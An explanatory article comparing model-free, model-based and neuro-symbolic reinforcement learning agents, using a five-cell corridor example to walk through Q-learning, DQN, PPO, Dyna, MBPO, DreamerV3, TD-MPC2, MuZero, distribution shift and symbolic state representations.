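# Model-free, model-based and neuro-symbolic reinforcement learning: data needs, interpretability and failure

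## What are the three kinds of agent, and how do they overlap?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from reward. The agent tries actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Nobody tells it which action was correct, so it has to discover by trial which actions bring the most reward in the long run. This is hard because a good action may bring reward only many steps later. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Atari video games and the board game Go, control robots and set prices in simulated markets.

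A model-free agent learns directly what to do. A model-based agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to decide or to practise. A neuro-symbolic agent holds part of its knowledge as named concepts and rules that a person can read. An agent can be both neuro-symbolic and model-based. Treating the three kinds as mutually exclusive causes a lot of confusion about which works better.

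### A corridor with two exits

In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can step left or right from every cell. Stepping left out of cell 1 ends the episode with a reward of 4, and stepping right out of cell 5 ends it with a reward of 2. All other steps give no reward.

The state is the cell the agent is in, the actions are left and right, and the rewards are the 4, the 2 and the zeros. An observation is what the agent's sensors receive, such as a reading of the cell number in this corridor or an image of the screen in a video game. In the corridor, the observation usually matches the state, but a faulty sensor can make them differ.

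Most agents count a reward for less the later it comes. The discount, written γ, sets how much less, and the total that the agent tries to maximise is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the next step, R₂ for the step after it, and so on. Let γ be 0.9. From cell 3, walking left brings 0, 0 and then 4, for a total of 0.9² × 4 = 3.24. Walking right brings 0, 0 and then 2, for a total of 1.62.

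A policy is the rule, learned or written, by which an agent chooses an action in each state. "Always left" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. Value is the total discounted reward expected from a state, or from an action taken in a state, and it depends on what the agent does afterwards. If it plays as well as possible after the first step, the ten action values of the corridor are these:

| First step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
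|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Right | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 | 2.36 | 2.00 |

Moving left has the higher value in every cell, even cell 5, which is one step from the smaller reward. This depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.8, moving left from cell 5 would be worth only 1.64, so the agent there should take the smaller reward of 2.

### What each kind holds after training

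After training, a model-free agent has values or a policy. In the corridor, it might store the ten numbers above and pick the larger one in each cell, or it might store just five arrows, all pointing left. In both cases, it doesn't store the reasons for its choices. You can't tell from the value 3.24 that cell 2 comes next or that the reward at the end is 4.

A model-based agent has a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. For the corridor, this is a list of ten entries such as "cell 3, left: cell 2, reward 0". The agent can chain the entries to follow each route to its exit and compare 3.24 with 1.62 when it has to choose. It can also use the entries to generate imaginary steps and train a policy on them. A sequence of steps, real or predicted, is called a rollout.

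The word "model" can mislead here because it has several meanings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts two of them. Economists mean a specification of preferences, beliefs and constraints, while reinforcement learning researchers mean the probabilities of the next state together with the reward function. In everyday talk about AI, any trained neural network is a "model". Most model-free agents contain a model in that loose sense, but they lack a predictor of the environment.

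A neuro-symbolic agent combines neural networks with concepts (named properties or relations), rules, decision trees or programs. If the agent sees the corridor through a camera, a network might turn the image into the concept "the larger reward is to the left", and a readable rule might then map that concept to a left step. A concept's grounding is its link to the raw observations in which it holds. If the grounding is bad, a sensible rule still produces bad actions because it is applied to false facts.

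### Two questions under three labels

"Model-free" and "model-based" answer the question whether the agent uses a world model. "Neuro-symbolic" answers a separate question, about the form of its knowledge. Crossing the two gives four cells:

| | No world model | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural knowledge | DQN, PPO | DreamerV3, MuZero |
| Partly symbolic knowledge | SCoBots | Concept-Grounded World Models |

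Among model-free agents, DQN learns action values from screen images, and PPO adjusts a policy directly. Among model-based agents, DreamerV3 trains its policy on predicted rollouts, whereas MuZero uses a learned model to search ahead before it moves. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides these neural systems in the same way, with PPO among the policy methods and MuZero under planning and models. SCoBots are model-free and neuro-symbolic, choosing actions from readable properties of objects and relations between them. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) combines the model-based and neuro-symbolic approaches in a world model whose states are truth values of named concepts.

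The table is most useful for interpreting a report that one kind of agent beat another. Comparing SCoBots with PPO tests symbolic against neural knowledge, because neither agent has a world model. DreamerV3 and PPO both use neural knowledge, so comparing them tests the effect of having a world model. Between Concept-Grounded World Models and DQN, both the world model and the type of knowledge differ, so a win could come from the planning, the concepts or what people wrote into the rules.

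The borders between these kinds are also blurred. The symbolic row is marked "partly" because its agents still need a network to recognise their concepts in an image. On the other axis, an agent that stores its real past steps and relearns from them is still model-free, because it does not predict steps that have not happened.

### Where the distinctions came from

The idea that an animal might learn the layout of its world, and not just a set of habits, goes back to experiments on rats. In some of them, rats wandered through a maze for days without food. Once food appeared, they soon ran the maze about as well as rats that had found food there from the start. The American psychologist Edward Tolman took such results as evidence that rats form a "cognitive map", and gave the idea its best-known statement in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). Later researchers linked Tolman's work to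 the world models used in model-based learning. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that framing Tolman's article by later psychology badly distorts its meaning, which is a reason not to call it the first theory of model-based learning.

Model-based reinforcement learning has a firmer starting point in Dyna, which Sutton (1990) introduced in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its values and policy, as well as a world model. It then draws some number of imaginary steps from the world model and uses the same learning rule to update its values and policy from them. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested this on a maze of 6 by 9 cells with 0, 10 or 100 imaginary steps per real step.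 With 100, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, it already had a policy for much of the maze, while the agent without imaginary steps had learned only the last move before the goal.

Dyna also shows how similar model-free and model-based agents can be. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes an agent in which "no planning intervenes between perception and action". To act, a Dyna agent looks up a stored response, as a model-free agent would, but it uses a world model to generate experience for training those responses. An agent therefore counts as model-based if it uses a world model either to plan its actions or to generate training experience.

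A world model also didn't guarantee that the agent could cope with change. In a further test, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two versions of Dyna found the new route after about 800 more steps. A third version also had a world model and drew just as many imaginary steps from it, but it collected almost no more reward because its learning rule was different.

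In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan applied this distinction to the brain. They proposed that it has both a model-free learner, which caches values, and a model-based learner, which searches a tree of predicted consequences. Their main evidence came from experiments in which rats learn to press a lever for food and the experimenters then make the food less appealing, for instance by pairing it with illness. Moderately trained rats press less afterwards, which fits a search that takes the food's new value into account. Rats trained for a long time on a single lever keep pressing, as they would if they relied on a cached value.

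In the theory, whichever system is more certain of its estimate takes control. Tree search is more certain early on, because each new experience immediately affects the estimates for every state. But every step of search adds some error, so after long training the cache can become more certain for actions far from the reward. Daw and colleagues simulated a simplified version of the tasks and matched the pattern of the animal results, but did not attempt a close numerical fit. Their account explains why one animal might need both methods, but it is weaker evidence about how today's artificial agents behave.

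The symbolic methods in the table have a separate origin in classical AI, where people wrote knowledge by hand as logical statements. In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) proposed combining this approach with deep learning. They argued that the neural agents of the time had four faults: they needed very large amounts of data, failed on tasks only slightly different from the training task, reacted without planning, and were opaque. To address these faults, they used a neural network to turn raw images into symbols and a symbolic component to choose actions based on those symbols.

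Three of these complaints concern how neural networks learn and store knowledge. The complaint about planning concerns the lack of a world model, though a neural agent can have one. The proposal therefore addressed both questions in the table together, but its prototype tested much less. In a simple game of collecting crosses and avoiding circles, the prototype far outperformed a fully neural agent when the layout was random, but Garnelo and colleagues acknowledged that its symbolic part did very little high-level reasoning. They had also built in some common sense, such as the assumption that objects persist from one frame to the next. The result is evidence for giving an agent objects and relations to learn from, but it provides hardly any evidence for symbolic planning.

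### Four ways the corridor can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it meets later. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by what has changed in a single step of interaction. They write the probability of a step as a product:

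p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. The first factor is a source of shift only at the start of an episode, since later states follow from earlier ones. Four of the five factors belong to the environment and the sensors, and each produces one kind of shift.

A shift in the starting state doesn't change the corridor. Suppose every training episode began in cell 3 and the agent now begins in cell 5. Left is still the best action there, but an agent that quickly learned to walk left from cell 3 has had little practice in cells 4 and 5, so it may take the smaller reward of 2.

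If a wall goes up between cells 2 and 3, the dynamics change, because the same action in the same cell now leads somewhere else. From cell 3, the best plan is now to walk right, for a return of 1.62. An agent that still follows "always left" pushes against the wall and earns nothing.

A reward shift changes the reward for the same step. If the reward at the left exit drops from 4 to 1, the best action switches from left to right in all five cells. Even in cell 1, next to the left exit, walking to the far end is now worth 1.31, compared with 1 for leaving by the left exit.

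An observation shift changes only what the agent observes. Suppose the sensor reverses the cell numbers, so that cell 1 reads as 5 and cell 2 as 4. This doesn't harm the "always left" policy, which ignores the reading. But if the right exit had given a reward of 3 throughout, the best policy would have been to go right in cell 5 and left everywhere else, and the reversed sensor would make that policy fail. The agent would read 5 in cell 1 and step right, then read 4 in cell 2 and step left, moving between the two cells forever without reaching an exit.

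The remaining factor, p(a | s, o), covers changes in how the agent's policy runs, for example after an engineer compresses the network to fit a smaller chip. It has little bearing on the choice between kinds of agent. Wibowo and colleagues also separate what changes from when it changes, since a wall can be added between training and use or in the middle of a run. They found that the ranking of methods varied with the factor that changed, so calling a method "robust to distribution shift" is uninformative unless the shift is specified.

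### What it means to fail gracefully

An agent fails gracefully if, under shift, it loses little performance, does little harm and gives warning. The three can come apart.

Lost performance is the easiest to measure, but the agent's score should be compared with the best score possible under the new conditions. With the wall in place, an agent that starts in cell 3 and keeps pressing left drops from 3.24 to 0. No agent could have earned more than 1.62, so the wall accounts for half of the drop and the agent's actions account for the other half. A zero-shot test measures performance under new conditions with no further learning, while a recovery test lets the agent keep learning and tracks how far and how fast its score recovers.

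The score may not reflect harm. Suppose the agent is a cleaning robot and builders have replaced the left exit with an open stairwell. A robot that halts in cell 1 and a robot that falls down the stairs can both score 0, because the score counts only what the designers included in the reward.

A warning is a usable signal that comes early enough for a person or a backup controller to step in. At the wall, a world model predicts cell 2 but the sensor reads cell 3, so the mismatch shows after one step. Stored values show the same event less clearly. The agent's estimate for cell 3 was 3.24, but a step that leaves it there has a value of only 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92. A designer has to connect either discrepancy to an alarm before it can warn anyone.

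## How does an agent learn with and without a world model?

An agent in the corridor starts without the table of action values and can learn them in two ways. It can correct its stored values a little after every real step, or it can record where each action leads and then calculate the values from that record. Both methods produce the same values here, but they differ in how many real steps they need and how much calculation they do between steps.

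### Q-learning in the corridor

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, in 1989. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every action in every state and changes it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate of the action's value and the stored one. The learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference the agent corrects in each update. When a step ends the episode, there is no next state, so the new estimate is just the reward.

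Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, all values start at 0, and the agent starts each episode in cell 3 and walks left. On the first pass, only the value of "left" in cell 1 changes, rising from 0 to 0.5 × 4 = 2 when the agent exits. On the second pass, the agent steps from cell 2 into cell 1, whose best stored value is now 2, so "left" in cell 2 rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9. The value of "left" in cell 3 stays at 0 until the third pass.

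| Value of "left" | Cell 3 | Cell 2 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| After pass 3 | 0.41 | 1.80 | 3.50 |
| After pass 4 | 1.01 | 2.48 | 3.75 |
| Final value | 3.24 | 3.60 | 4.00 |

The effect of the reward moves back one cell per pass. With a reward several hundred steps away, plain Q-learning would need several hundred passes before the first state's value changed.

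The agent also has to try actions that look worse. If its first few exits were all on the right, the values of "right" would rise above 0 while those of "left" stayed at 0. An agent that always took the higher-valued action could then settle for 1.62 from cell 3 and never discover the 3.24. Q-learning agents therefore usually take a random action with some small probability. The update uses the value of the best next action even if the agent takes a different one, so the agent can learn the values of one policy while following another. This is called off-policy learning. It lets the agent reuse old experience, because the record of an old step still shows where the action led and what reward it brought.

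### DQN: a network in place of the table

A table works for ten values, but not for an Atari game, where the agent may never see exactly the same screens twice. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN). It takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one value for each available action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error between its output and the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

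Using a neural network to estimate values creates two difficulties. Changing a weight to correct one value also changes the values of other states, including those used to compute the target, so the target moves as the network trains. Successive frames of a game are also nearly identical, while the usual training methods for neural networks work best on varied, independent examples.

DQN's remedy is a replay memory. The agent stores each step as a state, action, reward and next state, and keeps the most recent million frames. After each new step, it trains on 32 stored steps drawn at random. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for this. Each step can be used in many updates, random draws break up runs of similar frames, and the memory averages over many past policies. Without that averaging, a network that favours moving left would train mostly on the left side of the screen, which could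 lock in the preference or make the values diverge. A later version of DQN also computes the targets with a second copy of the network, which is updated only occasionally.

Replay also speeds up learning in the corridor. After the agent first exits on the left, its memory holds three steps. If it then replays the step from cell 2 to cell 1, the value of "left" in cell 2 rises to 0.9 without a second walk.

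To use the same settings for every game, Mnih and colleagues trained DQN with all positive rewards set to 1 and all negative ones set to −1, which can change the task the agent learns. In the corridor, both exits would then give a reward of 1, and the best move from cell 4 would change from left to right, because going right would be worth 0.9 and going left only 0.73. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that an agent trained this way can't tell large rewards from small ones, though DQN still outperformed earlier methods on six of the seven games they tried.

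### PPO: adjusting the policy itself

Policy gradient methods use a network that outputs a probability for each action, instead of choosing the action with the highest value. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The advantage measures this difference as the value of the action minus the value of the state under the current policy.

Suppose the policy in the corridor chooses left or right with equal probability. Cell 1 then has a value of 2.90 and cell 2 a value of 2.00. Stepping left from cell 1 yields 4, an advantage of 1.10. Stepping right yields 0.9 × 2.00 = 1.80, an advantage of −1.10. The basic update multiplies each advantage by the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely, then averages over a batch of steps. It therefore raises the probability of stepping left in cell 1 and lowers the probability of stepping right.

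But these advantages describe the coin toss. Once the policy has changed a good deal, they are out of date, and repeated updates on the same batch can wreck it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to get several updates out of a batch safely. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent collected the batch, and let A be the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

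min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2. In cell 1, the probability of left starts at 0.5. Raising it increases the objective until ρ reaches 1.2, a probability of 0.6, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. The minimum matters in the opposite case. If updates from other states drag the probability of left down to 0.3, ρ is 0.6 and the two terms are 0.66 and 0.88. The minimum selects the unclipped 0.66, so the update still pushes the probability back up. Clipping removes the incentive to move further in a profitable direction, but it is not a hard limit on the policy.

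A PPO agent runs several copies of its policy for a fixed number of steps, estimates the advantages with a learned value network, trains on the batch for several passes and then collects a new one. Unlike DQN, it can't reuse a million old frames, because both the probability ratio and the advantage in its objective refer to the policy that collected the data.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2. Without clipping or a penalty, it averaged −0.39, though the average was negative only because of one task, a running cheetah. Researchers now use the same clipped objective to train language models. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an easily computed approximation to a trust region, which limits how far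 one update may move the policy.

PPO is still model-free, because its value network doesn't predict the next state.

### The same corridor with a world model

Now suppose the agent has tried both actions in all five cells and recorded the ten results. It can stand still and compute. Starting from 0 everywhere, it sweeps through the cells and replaces each value with the best one-step prediction:

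V(s) ← max [r + γV(s′)]

where the maximum runs over the two actions, and V(s′) comes from the previous sweep.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Sweep 2 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Sweep 3 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Sweep 4 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.00 |
| Sweep 5 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 |

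A sixth sweep changes none of the values. The larger reward still spreads one cell at a time, but each advance now requires a sweep of arithmetic instead of a walk through the corridor. Cells 4 and 5 first take their values from the right exit, and the calculation corrects them when the value of the left exit reaches those cells.

Rawat compares two ways of learning values. Sweeping over all states with known transitions converges at a geometric rate, meaning each sweep shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor. Learning from one sampled step at a time has slower guaranteed convergence, but it doesn't require known transitions, and each update takes little computation. An agent playing an Atari game or controlling a robot can't get a complete list of transitions, so it has to learn an approximate world model and can compute with only a small part of it. Agents differ in how they use that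 computation.

### Use one: more experience to train on

Sutton's Dyna trains on single predicted steps. Longer rollouts would show more of the consequences of the current policy, but the errors of a learned model build up along the way. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proposed a compromise, model-based policy optimization or MBPO. It repeats these steps:

1. Train the world model on all the real steps so far.
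2. Take a real step with the current policy and store it.
3. Pick many stored states at random. From each one, let the current policy act inside the world model for k steps, and store the predictions separately.
4. Update the policy on the predicted steps with SAC, a model-free algorithm that trains a policy together with its action values.

The rollouts branch off from real states, so the model only has to predict a few steps at a time, even when a task lasts a thousand. Dyna is the case where the rollout length k is 1. MBPO's world model is a group of networks that each predict a range of possible next states. The agent picks one network at random for each predicted step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any single network's mistakes.

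Janner and colleagues also worked out how long the rollouts should be. They proved that the policy's real return is at least its return in the branched rollouts minus a penalty:

2r_max [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π / (1 − γ) + kε_m / (1 − γ) ]

Here r_max is the largest reward, ε_π measures how far the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error on a single step under the current policy. The first two terms shrink as k grows, because more of the experience comes from the current policy. The last term grows with k. If ε_m is small enough, the best k is greater than 0.

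An earlier form of the bound behind MBPO assumed the worst case for how much accuracy a model loses when the policy changes. Taken literally, it implied that the model should not be used at all. That conclusion changed after measurements showed that models trained on more data lost less accuracy when the policy changed. The case for MBPO therefore rests partly on an observed property of particular networks, not on the proof alone.

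*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that this scheme uses the store of real steps both to train the model and to supply the starting states for rollouts. The rollouts therefore begin where the training data has made the model's predictions accurate.

DreamerV3 trains its policy entirely within the latent state, the world model's summary of the situation. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) built this state from a running memory h and a set of discrete variables z. A recurrent network computes h from the previous latent state and action, and an encoder samples z given h and the current observation. Another network predicts z from h alone, so the agent can continue without observations by computing the next h, predicting z, choosing an action and repeating.

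The world model is trained on three objectives. The first is to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The second is to predict a z that matches the encoder's z. The third, which has a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce a z that is easy to predict.

To train the policy, the agent takes latent states from replayed real experience and rolls each one forward 16 steps. A policy network chooses the actions in these imagined rollouts, and a value network, the critic, estimates the rewards that come after they end. The critic's estimate matters a great deal because DreamerV3's discount is 0.997, so a reward 16 steps away keeps 95 per cent of its value. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that this training runs entirely on latent states, so the agent does not need to generate images to improve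 its policy. In the real environment, the agent samples each action from the policy network without lookahead.

### Use two: a short plan at every decision

TD-MPC2, a controller for simulated robots by Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, does its lookahead at the moment of acting. An encoder turns the observation into a latent state. The agent then goes through the following routine:

1. Sample many short sequences of actions, most of them from a bell curve around the current best guess and some from a learned policy.
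2. Run each sequence through the world model and add up the predicted rewards, plus a learned value for the state where the sequence ends.
3. Move the bell curve towards the sequences with the highest totals, and repeat a fixed number of times.
4. Carry out only the first action, observe the result and plan again, starting from the remainder of the old plan.

The corridor shows why a plan needs a learned value at its end. From cell 3, a two-step plan can't reach either exit, so every sequence has a total reward of 0. When the learned value of the cell where the plan ends is included, walking left twice scores 0.9² × 4 = 3.24, and walking right twice scores about 2.1. This stored value is a model-free ingredient that estimates the reward beyond the plan. Replanning also limits the damage from a bad prediction, because the agent sees the real outcome of each action before it chooses the next.

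### Use three: searching a tree

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, which compares branching futures using a learned model with three functions. The first converts past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns its value and a probability for each possible action.

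Before each move, MuZero builds a tree with the current hidden state at its root. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, favouring actions that look promising, then extends the path by one hypothetical action and uses the new predictions to update the estimates along it. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero samples its move in proportion to how often the search tried each action at the root.

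MuZero also uses the search results to train its network. The search combines many predictions, so the action probabilities it produces are usually better than the network's initial ones. MuZero trains the network to match them, which gives the next search a better starting point.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested what search contributes to MuZero. In Ms. Pacman, they kept a comparable network but replaced MuZero's training with model-free Q-learning and removed the search. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They suspect that the search gives a stronger training signal, but the experiment changed the training targets and the search together, so it can't separate their effects.

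### Value equivalence

The loss that trains MuZero's model compares three predictions with three targets, at the present state and for each of five hypothetical steps ahead:

loss = Σ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + a penalty on large weights

The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is a sum of real rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards that follow. The policy target is the set of action probabilities the search produces. The loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen.

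A model is value-equivalent if, from the same real starting state, a sequence of actions earns the same total reward in the model as in the environment. If a corridor's walls carried screens showing random pictures, a model that reconstructs observations would have to use capacity on those pictures. A value-equivalent model could ignore them, and it could treat a red corridor and a blue one as the same place if their exits gave the same reward. It may therefore lack information that would matter if the reward changed.

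MuZero's model counts as a world model because the agent can feed in an action it has not taken and get back a predicted consequence to plan with. It fits the usual definition only loosely, since the "next state" it predicts is a set of numbers with no fixed meaning.

| Agent | Targets for the world model | Use of the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna, MBPO | Next state, reward | Predicted steps for training |
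| DreamerV3 | Observation, reward, end of episode, next latent state | Predicted rollouts for training |
| TD-MPC2 | Next latent state, reward, value | Short plan at each decision |
| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | Tree search at each decision, and targets for training |

Researchers disagree about how much of the world a model should reproduce. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that models built to reconstruct images use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. Hansen and colleagues say that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to good control, so their model, TD-MPC2, has no decoder. But Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. They tested this on 14 tasks by blocking either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent state.

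The two positions can be reconciled. Rewards can be rare, but every frame supplies thousands of pixels, so a network trained to reconstruct frames can start learning long before the first reward. However, it also learns whatever else is on the screen, including details irrelevant to the task.

### When a memory does the work of a model

DQN's replay memory lets an agent improve between real steps without new data, which is also the main argument for using a world model. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) presents one general algorithm that alternates between real steps and "planning" steps. Planning here means any extra computation that improves predictions or behaviour without new data. The algorithm can be Dyna if the planning steps use a learned model, or DQN if they use a replay memory.

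They argue that a perfect model of everything the agent has seen, if used only to regenerate steps from states the agent actually visited, would give the same results as replaying those steps from memory. An imperfect model used this way should therefore do no better than replay, and it takes more computation.

To test this, they compared SimPLe, which trains its policy only on steps from a learned model of Atari, with a version of Rainbow that they adjusted for small amounts of data. Rainbow did better on 17 of 26 games with about the same amount of real play. This refutes the idea that learning from little data requires a world model. However, Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using a memory instead of a model.

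van Hasselt and colleagues also found a danger specific to learned models. With values that are a linear function of the state's features, they proved that learning from uniformly replayed full episodes is stable. If a learned model generates the next states instead, the same updates can diverge. The model may lead to states that never serve as starting points for an update, so their values drift without correction.

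However, the memory can't return the result of an action the agent didn't take, and in a rich environment it rarely contains the exact state the agent is in now. A learned model can generalise to untried actions and unfamiliar states, which makes it useful for choosing actions. In a small grid world with four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues let an agent search ahead with a learned model before each move, and deeper searches reduced the number of steps it needed.

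An agent can also run its model backwards to predict which state and action might have led to a real state. If that prediction is wrong, the agent assigns a wrong value to a state that may not exist, whereas a wrong forward prediction distorts the value of a real state. In the same four-room environment, the agent learned faster with backward planning than with forward planning.

The argument for replay applies only partly to MBPO. MBPO's rollouts begin in stored states, but the current policy chooses the actions, so after the first step a rollout may reach states that are not in the stored data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* counts this as an advantage because the training data then reflect the agent's current behaviour rather than its old behaviour. Whether this advantage outweighs the model's errors depends on how well the model generalises, which Janner and colleagues had to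 measure.

### Model-free agents that predict their own future

Some recent agents learn to predict but don't plan with their predictions. SPR, an agent for Atari, and MR.Q, which covers both games and robot control, train their networks to predict the latent state that they will compute from a future observation. MR.Q also predicts rewards and the end of the episode. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) call such methods self-predictive in *NASDAQ*. Prediction is an extra training task that forces the latent state to contain what matters for the future. Both agents still learn their values from real, stored steps, so they count as model-free, even though MR.Q contains most of the parts of a world model.

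A piece of linear algebra suggests why this might work. Acharjee and Ravindran (2026), in *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, describe each pair of state and action by a vector z and estimate its value as a weighted sum, zᵀw. A model-free agent adjusts w with updates like those of Q-learning until it stops changing. A model-based agent fits one set of weights, w_r, to predict the reward and a matrix, W, to predict the next z, and then adds up the discounted future:

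w = w_r + γWw_r + γ²W²w_r + …

Both routes end at the same w, the solution of w = w_r + γWw. In the corridor, for example, if each pair of cell and action has its own entry in z and the policy is fixed at "always left", both routes produce 4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on. Acharjee and Ravindran also proved that the error in the values is at most 1 / (1 − γ) times a combination of the errors in predicting the reward and the next vector, so better prediction guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the values.

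Their agent, Unified Latent Dynamics, trains its latent states by predicting three to five steps ahead, and an ordinary policy network chooses its actions. Unlike in the theorem, its value network is non-linear and its prediction target is simplified, so the proof motivates the agent's design but guarantees nothing about it. In tests on 80 tasks, it scored above both DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 in three of four groups and a little below DreamerV3 on Atari. Acharjee and Ravindran conclude that the real benefit of a world model may be the representation an agent learns while building it, rather than the planning.

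MuZero's results support that conclusion only for some tasks. On Atari, the fully trained agent played well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to using the policy network alone, and the gains from further search levelled off at around 100 simulations. In Go, planning made a much larger difference, and MuZero's search performed as well as one that used the true rules, even with about a hundred times the search time used in training.

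Liu and colleagues traced some of the differences between predictive agents to the scale of sensor readings. They examined OFENet, a model-free agent that predicts the next raw observation, on robots whose sensors produce numbers of very different sizes. The largest numbers accounted for most of the prediction error, so the network learned little about the small ones. On a task with a simulated running dog, OFENet scored 66 and MR.Q scored 300.

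Liu and colleagues then built an agent that rescales every sensor reading to a similar range before predicting it. The agent matched or beat leading self-predictive and model-based agents. Even with the prediction exercises switched off, it did only slightly worse than the best self-predictive agent on tasks of this type. Part of the apparent benefit of predicting latent states therefore came from scaling the inputs.

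## What does the symbolic part of a neuro-symbolic agent do?

The latent states of DreamerV3 and MuZero are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning. A neuro-symbolic agent also computes with numbers, but people decide in advance what some of them stand for, such as whether a cell contains a wall. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, sort readable agents by which component people can read: the inputs, the model of transitions and rewards, or the decision-making. Treating rewards separately from transitions gives four places for symbols:

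| Where the symbols are | What the agent learns | What people usually supply |
|---|---|---|
| State | How to find objects in an image | The kinds of object and property that matter |
| Policy | Which rules to use, and how much weight each gets | The concepts that rules may mention |
| Training signal | A policy, often a neural one | The stages of the task, and a test for completing each |
| World model | How to recognise concepts in an image | The rules by which the concepts change |

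One agent can have symbols in several of these places. Rules in the policy, for example, need a symbolic state to apply to.

### Symbols in the state

A symbolic state is usually a list of objects and their properties. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the list has entries for the submarine, the oxygen gauge and each diver and shark. Each entry holds a position, a direction and, for the gauge, a level.

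The agent calculates concepts from this list. "Close by" can be a smooth function of the distance between two objects, near 1 when they are close and near 0 when they are far apart. A value in between, such as 0.7, is a degree of truth. Gradient-based training needs these degrees because it makes small changes to weights and measures small changes in the output. Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, describe the drawback as a trade-off in which more learnable representations are less interpretable.

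The same word can also need a different calculation in each game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "left of". In Kangaroo, the player is "left of the ladder" only when on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth, and in Skiing the position that matters is the midpoint between two flags.

Getting the list of objects from an image is a separate learning problem. Networks such as SPACE and Slot Attention discover objects without labels, but engineers have to train them before reinforcement learning begins. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this work with pretrained networks that trace the outlines of objects, plus a few annotated frames. One such network, SAM2, traces outlines better than another, Cutie, on standard video tests, but agents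 learned more from Cutie's output, which keeps more information about where things are. In both cases the output for each object is a vector, so the agent has separate objects but no named concepts.

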